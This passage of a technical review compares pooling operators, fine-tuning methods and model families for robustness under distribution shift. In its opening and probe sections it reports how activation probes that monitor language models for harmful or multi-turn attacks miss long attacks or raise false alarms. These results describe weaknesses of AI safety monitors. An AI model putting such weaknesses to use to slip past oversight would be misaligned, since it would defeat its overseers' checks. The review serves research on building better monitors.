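The evidence for a trade-off is weaker. Attention within windows missed fewer short attacks than ordinary attention and far fewer long ones, and it raised false alarms by at most about one percentage point. Adding long prompts to the training data also fixed the attention probe, though it made training 22 times as expensive. The failure therefore came from weights learned on short prompts, not from attention pooling itself.

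Random seeds probably don't explain the main differences. Even with the best of 100 seeds, the linear mean probe had a weighted test error of 6.1%, compared with 2.6% for the windowed attention probe that the team selected. The choice of threshold is harder to rule out, because each probe used one threshold for texts of all lengths. In the worked example, a harmful text of 10,000 tokens has a mean of −0.195 and a harmless one has a mean of −0.200, so a separate threshold for long texts could in principle distinguish them. But the means of harmless texts probably differ from each other by more than this gap of 0.005.

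The probes ranked differently under other distribution shifts. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 5.4% of the attacks spread over several turns, while the mean probe missed 63.3%. But it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 8.2% for the mean probe.

Kramár and colleagues also compared the operators on ID data, using a smaller language model and public datasets on topics such as news and ethics. Ordinary attention was narrowly ahead, with a median AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for both the windowed and max versions. Ordinary attention was therefore the best operator on ID data but one of the worst on long attacks, though the two results are not directly comparable because the tasks and the language model differ.

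### Comparisons on in-distribution data

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, ran a much broader comparison. They trained simple classifiers on frozen encoders, whose weights stay fixed, for images, text and time series. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data. A selection of their accuracies (in %) shows how much the best operator varies:

| Task | Encoder | Start or last token | Mean | Max | Attention |
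|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | ViT-small | 77.5 | 71.5 | 56.8 | 64.8 |
| Types of scene | ViT-small | 54.5 | 56.9 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
| Banking queries | BERT | 77.2 | 85.1 | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Banking queries | Llama 3 8B | 45.1 | 87.6 | 75.3 | 51.1 |
| Next word (correct if in top ten) | GPT-2 | 84.6 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 53.3 |

These gaps are far larger than the 0.27 points by which mean pooling raised the ID score in *Baszta*. One likely reason is that a frozen encoder can't adapt to the operator. A fine-tuned encoder can learn to put the information needed for classification in the outputs that the operator uses.

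Some of the differences may also come from the training settings. On several time-series tasks, summing the vectors worked better than averaging them, although the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor when the number of vectors is fixed. Ennadir and colleagues attribute this to the sum's larger magnitude, which speeds up learning at a fixed learning rate. With more training or a higher learning rate, the mean might have performed as well.

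Their theory bounds how far the pooled vector can move when the input changes by at most ε. For n tokens and d dimensions, the bound contains a factor that depends on the operator: 1/√n for the mean, 1 for a single token, √n for the sum and √min(n, d) for the maximum. With 100 tokens and at least 100 dimensions, these factors are 0.1, 1, 10 and 10.

The paper calls this property expressivity, the ability to tell similar inputs from dissimilar ones. But the formal definition only requires similar inputs to have similar outputs, so a model that mapped every input to the same vector would satisfy it. The mean also dampens real evidence along with noise. The theorem compares inputs of the same length, so it doesn't cover the shift that caused the failures on Gemini.

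Adding random noise to the inputs moved the pooled vector far more under the sum than under the mean, as the theory suggests. The experiments also used adversarial images to test how altered inputs affect classification errors. The attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded least often against the sum (10.9%, compared with 18.9% for the mean), although the sum's looser bound would suggest that it is easier to attack. When the allowed changes were almost three times as large, the rate for the mean rose to 28.2% while the rate for the sum stayed at 10.9%. An attack that does no better with larger changes may be failing for a technical reason, such as gradients that are too small to guide it, so this result is weak evidence that the sum is robust.

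In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared last-token reading with max pooling on three language models and two tasks, recognising true answers to questions and recognising positive restaurant and business reviews. On held-out in-distribution examples, max pooling had a lower AUC than last-token reading in all six combinations of model and task, by between 0.043 and 0.101.

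This comparison puts max pooling at a disadvantage. Sadeghi and Becker fitted w on the last token of each text and then applied it to every token. Vectors in the middle of a text have a different distribution from those at its end, so w was applied to data unlike its training data. They note that a direction fitted on all tokens might do better. They did refit the direction for mean pooling, and the differences were small. AUC fell by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and rose by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

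### A comparison with both scores

Neither study measures performance on a natural shift, and the Gemini study has no strictly ID test set for its main task. Bakker and Louizos (2026) come closer to what the question requires in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They trained probes to predict whether a safety classifier would label a language model's answer unsafe, using two collections of prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. They tested each probe on both collections, with six language models and three seeds.

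The standard probes average the vectors of all tokens in the answer. On BeaverTails, a probe trained on BeaverTails had an AUC of 0.965, and one trained on Toxic-chat had 0.839. On Toxic-chat, the probe trained on Toxic-chat had 0.886, and the one trained on BeaverTails had 0.727. These drops show that mean-pooled probes do worse under distribution shift, but they don't show whether another pooling operator would lose less.

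A second type of probe describes each answer by its angles to 600 reference examples. The vector for each reference example is either taken from the last token of its prompt or averaged over all tokens of the model's answer to that prompt. Switching from the last token to the average changed in-distribution AUC by at most 0.011 and raised average AUC on the other collection from 0.779 to 0.800.

When both the language model and the collection changed, the effect of switching to mean pooling depended on how Bakker and Louizos chose the probe to transfer. The switch lowered AUC from 0.701 to 0.658 when they averaged over all available probes, but raised it from 0.724 to 0.750 when they first picked the probe that did best on other labelled models.

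The experiment gives no sign that a higher ID score lowers robustness. But it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because one version uses the end of the prompt and the other uses the answer. It also changes the pooling only for the reference examples, not for the answers that the probe classifies. Still, it is the only one of these four studies with ID and natural OOD scores for two pooling choices on the same task. This experiment and the single runs in *Baszta* are too little evidence to establish that any operator has a general effect on robustness.

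### Why the best operator varies

The location of the evidence in the input probably explains part of the disagreement. Averaging works well when the evidence is spread over the whole input, as with the tone of a review or the layout of a scene, but much less well for a short harmful request inside a million tokens of code. For truthfulness, the last token has an advantage because the model has processed the complete claim by then. A distribution shift can move the evidence, for example if new users put the important sentence first, and an operator tuned to the old location may then fail.

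Input length can change the ranking of pooling operators even on ID data. When Ennadir and colleagues cut the inputs of one language task to 32 tokens, mean pooling had an F1 score of 0.702 and last-token pooling 0.621. At 128 tokens, last-token pooling was slightly ahead, at 0.781 to 0.771. Cutting off the end of a text changes the context available to the last token, so this result also depends on where in the text the evidence is.

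Pretraining determines what a single token's vector contains. Llama 3 was pretrained to predict the next word, and its last token's vector worked poorly for classifying banking queries when the encoder was frozen. In an image encoder without a start token, one patch's vector reached 48.8% accuracy on bird species, while the mean of the patch vectors reached 72.2%. A result for BERT's start token is therefore weak evidence about the last token of a GPT-style model.

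Learned pooling adds another source of error because its weights are learned from the training data. With few positive examples, many sets of weights fit equally well, including some that rely on incidental words in those examples. On the banking queries, attention pooling on Llama 3 had a standard deviation of 34 points between runs. The same operator on the much smaller GPT-2 reached 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6. None of the four studies varied only the number of positive examples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

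Developers can test for a length shift without collecting new labels. Adding harmless text to a request labelled harmful makes the input longer without changing the correct answer, and Kramár and colleagues built their long attacks this way. Testing for a shift to a new hospital or a new style of writing requires someone to label new examples.

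## Experiments on fine-tuning and other training choices

Many of the pooling experiments kept the encoder frozen. Training the encoder as well usually raises ID accuracy, but on some shifts OOD accuracy falls by more than ID accuracy rises. Several experiments found ways to avoid most of this drop.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

A classifier built on a pretrained encoder has a head, a final layer that turns the encoder's outputs, called features, into a prediction. For a new task, the head usually starts from random values. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains the whole network.

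Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how full fine-tuning can harm out-of-distribution accuracy. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, but not those of very different inputs. The head adapts to the changed features at the same time, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

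Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is their sum. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v is the new head. These features are perfect, so v = 1 gives the correct answer for every input. Now suppose that x₂ = 0 in all the training data. Linear probing finds v = 1. Full fine-tuning also changes b₁, and it stops once vb₁ = 1, whatever the two values are. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, which determines where training ends:

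| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0), ID | Prediction for (0, 1), OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 (from linear probing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer is 1 for both inputs. All three models are perfect on ID data, but two of them are wrong on OOD data because b₂ never changed. Stopping early would not help, since v moves from 0 to 0.79 or from 2 to 1.82 without reaching 1. Training the head first helps because full fine-tuning then has no error left to correct.

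Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing has no OOD error, while full fine-tuning from a random head has some OOD error at every step. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower ID error than linear probing because it can adapt them. The proof assumes that OOD inputs vary in directions that are absent from the training data. Their guarantee for training the head first applies only when the features are perfect.

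### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on image classifiers, using six ID datasets and ten OOD datasets:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The largest OOD gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing is on DomainNet, where models trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning reached 55.5% OOD accuracy and linear probing 79.7%. Linear probing also had higher ID accuracy on DomainNet, so this dataset shows no conflict between ID and OOD accuracy. The conflict remains when DomainNet is excluded, as full fine-tuning's average ID advantage grows from 2.2 to 3.7 points and its average OOD disadvantage shrinks from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

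Whether full fine-tuning or linear probing is more accurate out of distribution depends on the size of the shift. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the shift is small. On CIFAR-10.1, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for linear probing.

The two-step method had the best average accuracies and was clearly worse than another method in only a few comparisons. On satellite images, its ID accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning. On one OOD dataset, it scored 0.9 points lower than linear probing, a difference within the uncertainty of the runs.

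One further test supports the explanation, and another supports it partly. In the first, Kumar and colleagues used OOD labels to pick the best learning rate and stopping point for each method, and full fine-tuning still had lower OOD accuracy than linear probing (61.3% versus 67.1%). In the second, they measured how far features moved during full fine-tuning on one dataset. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. ID features moved more, as the theory predicts, but OOD features moved almost as much, whereas in the theory they don't move at all. Both distances were more than 15 times smaller with the two-step method, so its advantage may come from changing the encoder less overall.

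Later work found limits to this result. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on one DomainNet domain at a time and tested it on the others. Of the seven methods compared, linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). Methods that update a small set of weights inside the network did about as well as full fine-tuning.

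This reverses the earlier ranking on DomainNet. The experiments differ in the pretrained model, the training domains and the version of the dataset, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Kumar and colleagues predict that linear probing outperforms full fine-tuning only if the pretrained features already suit the new data, and in their own tests, full fine-tuning could do better when pretraining was weaker. Li and colleagues used a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, which may have prepared it poorly for diagrams and quick drawings.

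### Averaging the old and new weights

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions from the web. It can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy but often lowers its accuracy on other kinds of images.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with the same weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

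$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

This is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either model.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
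| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged at α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points but lowered it on the other four shifted datasets, including a drop of 12.3 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Averaging the weights then raised every score in the table, including the ImageNet score that fine-tuning had optimised. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore caused a loss of OOD accuracy that was not necessary for a high ImageNet score.

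The effect of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' weights is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the head, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. For example, if the zero-shot model scores "lemon" 3 points above "orange" for a sketch of a lemon, and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon", the average scores "lemon" 1 point above "orange".

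This equivalence no longer holds when fine-tuning changes every layer. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically gives a model no better than chance. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them, but why it stays high is an open question.

Choosing the best α for a given shift would require OOD labels, but α = 0.5 was close to the best in most experiments. On six further shifts, α = 0.5 raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over full fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

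The same paper has evidence for the selection claim. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, about the same as the in-distribution differences in *Baszta*, but the accuracies on shifted data differed by up to 8 points. Increasing the learning rate from a very low value to a moderate one raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on shifted data by 8.

Newer experiments confirm that averaging can help, though the gain varies by type of query. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a CLIP-style model fine-tuned on one collection of bird species lost some of its ability to match images and text for other species. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised the score on those other species from 71.6% to 82.3%, and on the training species from 91.1% to 91.5%. On another type of query, the score for the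 other species rose only from 13.7% to 15.1%. This experiment measures what a model retains about new classes, which is not quite the same as accuracy on known classes after a distribution shift.

*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that averaging improved all the baseline methods on DomainNet but made them worse on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap wildlife photographs. The paper attributes this to CLIP's poor zero-shot accuracy on such photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on iWildCam by averaging with a zero-shot model whose accuracy was below 30%. In speech models, *Speech-FT* (2025) warns that averaging alone may not be enough to preserve performance on other tasks, and adds a more conservative fine-tuning stage before the averaging. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust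 and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) still uses WiSE-FT as a baseline, and claims to improve on methods that fine-tune only the image encoder.

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuning on eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. For each variant, they fine-tuned a model on it and measured the average change in accuracy on the other seven. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the mean change was +0.7 points with linear probing, +1.3 with full fine-tuning, +2.3 with the two-step method and +3.6 with weight averaging. Only weight averaging and a related method that averages four models improved OOD accuracy whichever variant they used for fine-tuning.

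Some of these gains may be overstated. Several of the variants are altered copies of the same ImageNet validation photographs, so a model fine-tuned on the cartoons may have been trained on cartoon versions of the photographs that the drawings were made from. This problem affects all the methods, so it casts more doubt on the size of the gains than on the ranking of the methods.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

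Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its ID accuracy by a line fitted to other models. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end of training it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on the ObjectNet and ImageNet-R datasets. Models trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

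OOD accuracy can rise even as effective robustness falls. Suppose the line predicts 50% OOD accuracy for a model with 60% ID accuracy, and 70% for one with 80%. A model that moves from 60% ID and 55% OOD to 80% ID and 70% OOD loses all 5 points of its effective robustness but gains 15 points of OOD accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues report that both accuracies rose as effective robustness fell. Stopping when effective robustness peaked would have given a model that was more robust for its ID accuracy but less accurate on both ID and OOD data.

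The robust models' predictions were also unusual in violating Mania and Sra's dominance condition, under which a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Of the ImageNet images that every comparison model misclassified, the best robust model got about 10% right. Andreassen and colleagues looked through these 237 images and found no pattern.

The researchers tried to keep effective robustness until the end of training, but none of their attempts succeeded. When they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher. Retaining accuracy on the old task was therefore not enough to preserve robustness on the new one. The researchers note that weight averaging, a later method, produced models with high accuracy on both in-distribution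 and out-of-distribution data, but that it was limited to CLIP-style models.

### How pretraining data affects the result

Andreassen and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining datasets led to a higher peak in effective robustness. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of size and variety. They pretrained networks on different subsets of images and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, where the ID test photographs come from the same cameras as the training data and the OOD photographs from other cameras. They measured performance with macro F1.

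The number of pretraining images mattered most. Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as networks without pretraining, but those pretrained on 25,000 were clearly more robust, even though the fine-tuning set was about five times as large. Other properties of the pretraining data had surprisingly little effect. Pretraining on photographs of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on photographs of animals, although the task was to recognise animals. With the total number of images fixed, having four times as many classes gave the same result as having four times as many images per class. Very coarse labels reduced the benefit of pretraining but did not remove it.

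Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness declined over the course of fine-tuning, but other researchers saw no particular trend. Fine-tuning therefore does not always reduce effective robustness.

More pretraining data does not always make a fine-tuned model more robust. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, had the highest average accuracy on the ImageNet variants before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on one of these small variants, they were less accurate on the others than models pretrained on much less data. Accuracy on the other variants also collapsed for models pretrained on 400 million images, but not for those pretrained on 100 million. The collapse affected CLIP models but none of the models pretrained on labelled images.

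These findings are compatible with those of Ramanujan and colleagues, whose main experiments used labelled pretraining data and a fine-tuning set of 129,000 photographs. The findings also fit the idea of feature distortion, because changing a model's features during fine-tuning can do more harm when those features are better to begin with. For the LAION-2B models, linear probing preserved robustness best. A developer with a strong pretrained model and little task data therefore has particular reason to compare full fine-tuning with a more cautious method.

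### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters training inputs to increase the model's error and teaches the model to classify the altered inputs correctly. It can lower accuracy on ordinary data. According to Li and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) attributed this drop to the weak cues that models combine to reach high accuracy.

Suppose a model can use either one strong cue that is right 95% of the time or the average of 100 weak cues. Each weak cue has a mean of +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a variance of 1, so their average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who moves every weak cue by 0.6 towards the wrong class reduces this to 0.1%, while the strong cue is still right 95% of the time if it is too large for such a change to reverse. Natural shifts are usually less damaging. If a shift reduced the mean of every weak cue by a third, their average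 would still be right 97.7% of the time, and a model that used only the strong cue would be less accurate on both ID and OOD data.

Li and colleagues observed this difference between the two kinds of robustness during ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, test accuracy rose to about 90%. Accuracy on adversarial images peaked at about 25% early on and then fell to about 10%. On DomainNet, accuracy on other domains rose and levelled off, with only a slight decline at the end that also affected ID accuracy. (Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. In their formula, full fine-tuning doubles every weight of a linear classifier, which can't change any of its predictions.)

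Adversarial training could still affect robustness to natural shifts by changing which cues a model relies on. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, build on an earlier finding that adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts. To make the problem tractable, they train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the training examples, and train a second classifier on the result. They find that the perturbations can increase or decrease reliance on the shortcut, depending on how easily each cue separates the classes and how often the shortcut agrees with the label.

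A calculation for a simple linear classifier shows how the direction of the effect can change. The core cue has a mean of 1 towards the correct class. The shortcut has a mean of 1.5 towards the class it indicates, which is the correct class in a share ζ of the training examples, so its average signal towards the correct class is (2ζ − 1) × 1.5. Both cues have a variance of 1 around their means, and the perturbation moves each by 0.5 towards the wrong class.

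| Shortcut agrees with the label (ζ) | Average shortcut signal, before and after | Core signal, before and after | Change in the shortcut's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.35 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.50 | +26% |
| 80% | 0.90 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.50 | −11% |

The perturbation reduces both signals by the same amount, so the weaker signal loses a larger share. This makes the model more likely to rely on a very reliable shortcut and less likely to rely on a moderately reliable one, which matches Wang and colleagues' finding for perturbations that limit the change to each feature separately. They confirmed their predictions with standard adversarial training, but only on artificial data built to match the theory, so a developer can't use the results to determine which case applies to a real dataset.

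### Training recipes and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Modern training recipes combine many small changes, such as blending pairs of training images (MixUp) or training for longer. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied how such recipes affect OOD detection. It compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, using 21 detection methods and eight sets of unfamiliar images.

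Among models below the original recipe's ID accuracy of 76.2%, higher accuracy came with better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues call this a rise followed by a fall, but a correlation of −0.08 is very small. They report it as highly significant, which would not be possible for a correlation this small with only 56 observations, one per model. They seem to have counted every combination of model and detection method as a separate observation, although results from the same model are not independent. It is safer to conclude that higher ID accuracy no longer predicts better detection above 76.2%.

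Most of the models below 76.2% had undergone adversarial training, which lowered their ID accuracy, so the rise may reflect that training more than accuracy in general. The decline was pronounced for two detection methods that modify the network's internal activations, and absent for at least one other method. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation, including MixUp, makes the network's highest scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more, which would hurt detectors that rely on those scores.

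The unfamiliar images have no correct label among the ImageNet classes, so the study measures only detection and not OOD accuracy.

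## Comparisons across many trained models

Krumpl and colleagues compared finished models instead of changing one setting at a time. Most of the evidence for the inheritance claim comes from studies that make the same kind of comparison but measure OOD accuracy rather than OOD detection. These studies often find a strong upward trend between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, which seems hard to reconcile with the reversals in *Baszta*.

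### The fitted line and effective robustness

Researchers train many models on the same ID data, test each on an ID set and an OOD set, and plot one point per model. They then rescale both axes with the probit, the function Φ⁻¹ from the theory section, and fit a straight line. The rescaling helps because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend on the raw axes often has to bend near the top. With slope a and intercept b, the line gives each model an expected OOD accuracy of

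$$\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+b\big)$$

R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a model's distance above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))+b\big)$$

Suppose a = 0.8 and b = −0.3. The expected OOD accuracy is 76.6% for a model with 90% ID accuracy and 84.5% for one with 95%. A model with 90% ID and 80% OOD accuracy therefore has an effective robustness of 3.4 points.

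Making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. For example, if a model on the line has 95% ID and 84.5% OOD accuracy on a ten-class task, replacing half of its answers lowers those accuracies to 52.5% and 47.3%. The line predicts only 40.1% OOD accuracy at the new ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness rises from zero to 7.1 points. Effective robustness is useful for checking whether a method does more than raise ID accuracy, but it is a poor target by itself.

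### Where the line holds

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 test-set evaluations. Their models ranged from nearest neighbours and random forests to vision transformers. A selection of their results:

| ID data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
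| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The FMoW result matters most in practice because developers of satellite systems face images from new years and uneven performance across regions. The trend is looser on iWildCam, where a linear fit leaves almost half of the variation unexplained for models trained from scratch.

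On CIFAR-10 and another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2, the same study also systematically varied model size, regularisation and the optimiser, tested networks after every epoch, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. All these changes moved models along the existing line (R² = 0.99). Similar experiments on four other shifts, including FMoW, gave the same result. The inheritance claim has good support for these shifts and training choices.

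Pretraining had less uniform effects. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had higher in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on every dataset. On FMoW and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, they fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam they followed a different line, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also changed the relation between the two accuracies. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

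ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning fell on a separate line, on which the ID and OOD accuracies were closer together. Part of the usual drop on CIFAR-10.2 therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. The rest probably occurs because the new images are harder for current models, although people do about equally well on the original and rebuilt test sets.

### Where there is no line

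The clearest exception is Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% OOD. Random seeds can't fully explain this spread, because it remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) reduced the spread but did not remove it.

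Another possible cause is that patches from one slide look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, which greatly increased the variation in OOD accuracy. Filling the training set with such copies had a much smaller effect.

The line also became less regular on a version of iWildCam that split the ID photographs differently between training and testing, so the trend can depend on how researchers draw the ID test set. Miller and colleagues say that not all shifts produce lines, and they limit their conjecture about CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW to models trained by ordinary ERM on the ID data.

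Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues surveyed a much broader range of datasets in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* and found the linear trend to be one pattern among several. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks on image tasks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and 172 ID–OOD pairs built from 36 datasets. They trained some networks on a full dataset and others on only 10 or 100 images per class, compared full fine-tuning with training only the head, and tried three kinds of augmentation.

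For some dataset pairs, such as clip art and sketches, OOD accuracy rose steadily with ID accuracy. For others, models with nearly equal ID accuracies had very different OOD accuracies, as when models trained on sketches were tested on photographs. In some pairs, OOD accuracy stayed near zero regardless of ID accuracy because no model transferred anything useful, and in others the two accuracies showed no clear relationship. Wenzel and colleagues did not see OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose in any pair.

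Averages over many pairs look more orderly than the individual plots. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest average error both ID (10.1%) and OOD (36.4%), and DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). But ViT-B and ResNet-50 had the same average ID error (12.4%) and differed by 2.2 points OOD. These averages don't isolate the effect of architecture, because each network had its own pretraining procedure.

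Wenzel and colleagues concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy is still a good way to maximise out-of-distribution accuracy. They acknowledged that trade-offs may exist, but suspected that these are uncommon in test sets not designed to be adversarial.

### Inverse patterns within a single network

Teney and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They argue that earlier studies sampled too narrow a range of models, and that trying many architectures doesn't solve the problem because different architectures often learn similar solutions.

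Their main experiment uses Camelyon17 and ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, starting from random values, with ten new seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs. This gave 1,000 ordinary models.

They also trained deliberately diverse models. In each run, 24 copies of the last layer learned together from the same frozen features h, with an extra term in the loss:

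$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The gradient ∇g_i shows which features would change copy i's top score the most. If two copies respond to the same features, their gradients point the same way and the product is large. The extra term therefore pushes the copies to use different features. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this produced a wide range of ID accuracies.

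When each pretrained network was plotted separately, longer training of the last layer usually came with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, and for some networks the trend was visible only on enlarged plots. The trend was clear among the diverse models, which covered a much wider range. In several plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

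Pooling the networks can hide such a pattern. Suppose three networks each have ID accuracies of 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.2% after 1, 5 and 10 epochs. Over the same epochs, OOD accuracy falls from 71% to 70% to 69% in the first network, from 81% to 80% to 79% in the second, and from 91% to 90% to 89% in the third. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −1 within each network but only −0.10 across all nine points, because OOD accuracy varies far more between networks than it does during training. If the plot includes only the models trained for 10 epochs, the points form a vertical line because all three models have 95.2% ID accuracy.

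Teney and colleagues did the same with their real data. They kept only the ordinary models trained for 10 epochs, plotted all ten networks together, and got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The earlier study may have hidden inverse patterns in its 172 pairs, because it had narrowed learning rates and epoch counts to four preselected combinations, but this doesn't show that such patterns exist there.

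The experiment is limited because it retrains only the last layer and its clearest evidence comes from models trained with an unusual loss. Still, developers choose how long to train, and the ordinary models show the same decline on a small scale.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then trained models on five other datasets without the diversity term, using ten seeds and recording both scores after every epoch. Depending on the dataset, they compared ordinary training with class balancing, forms of MixUp and a correction for label shift. They did not know beforehand what patterns these datasets would show, and they report inverse patterns in four of the five.

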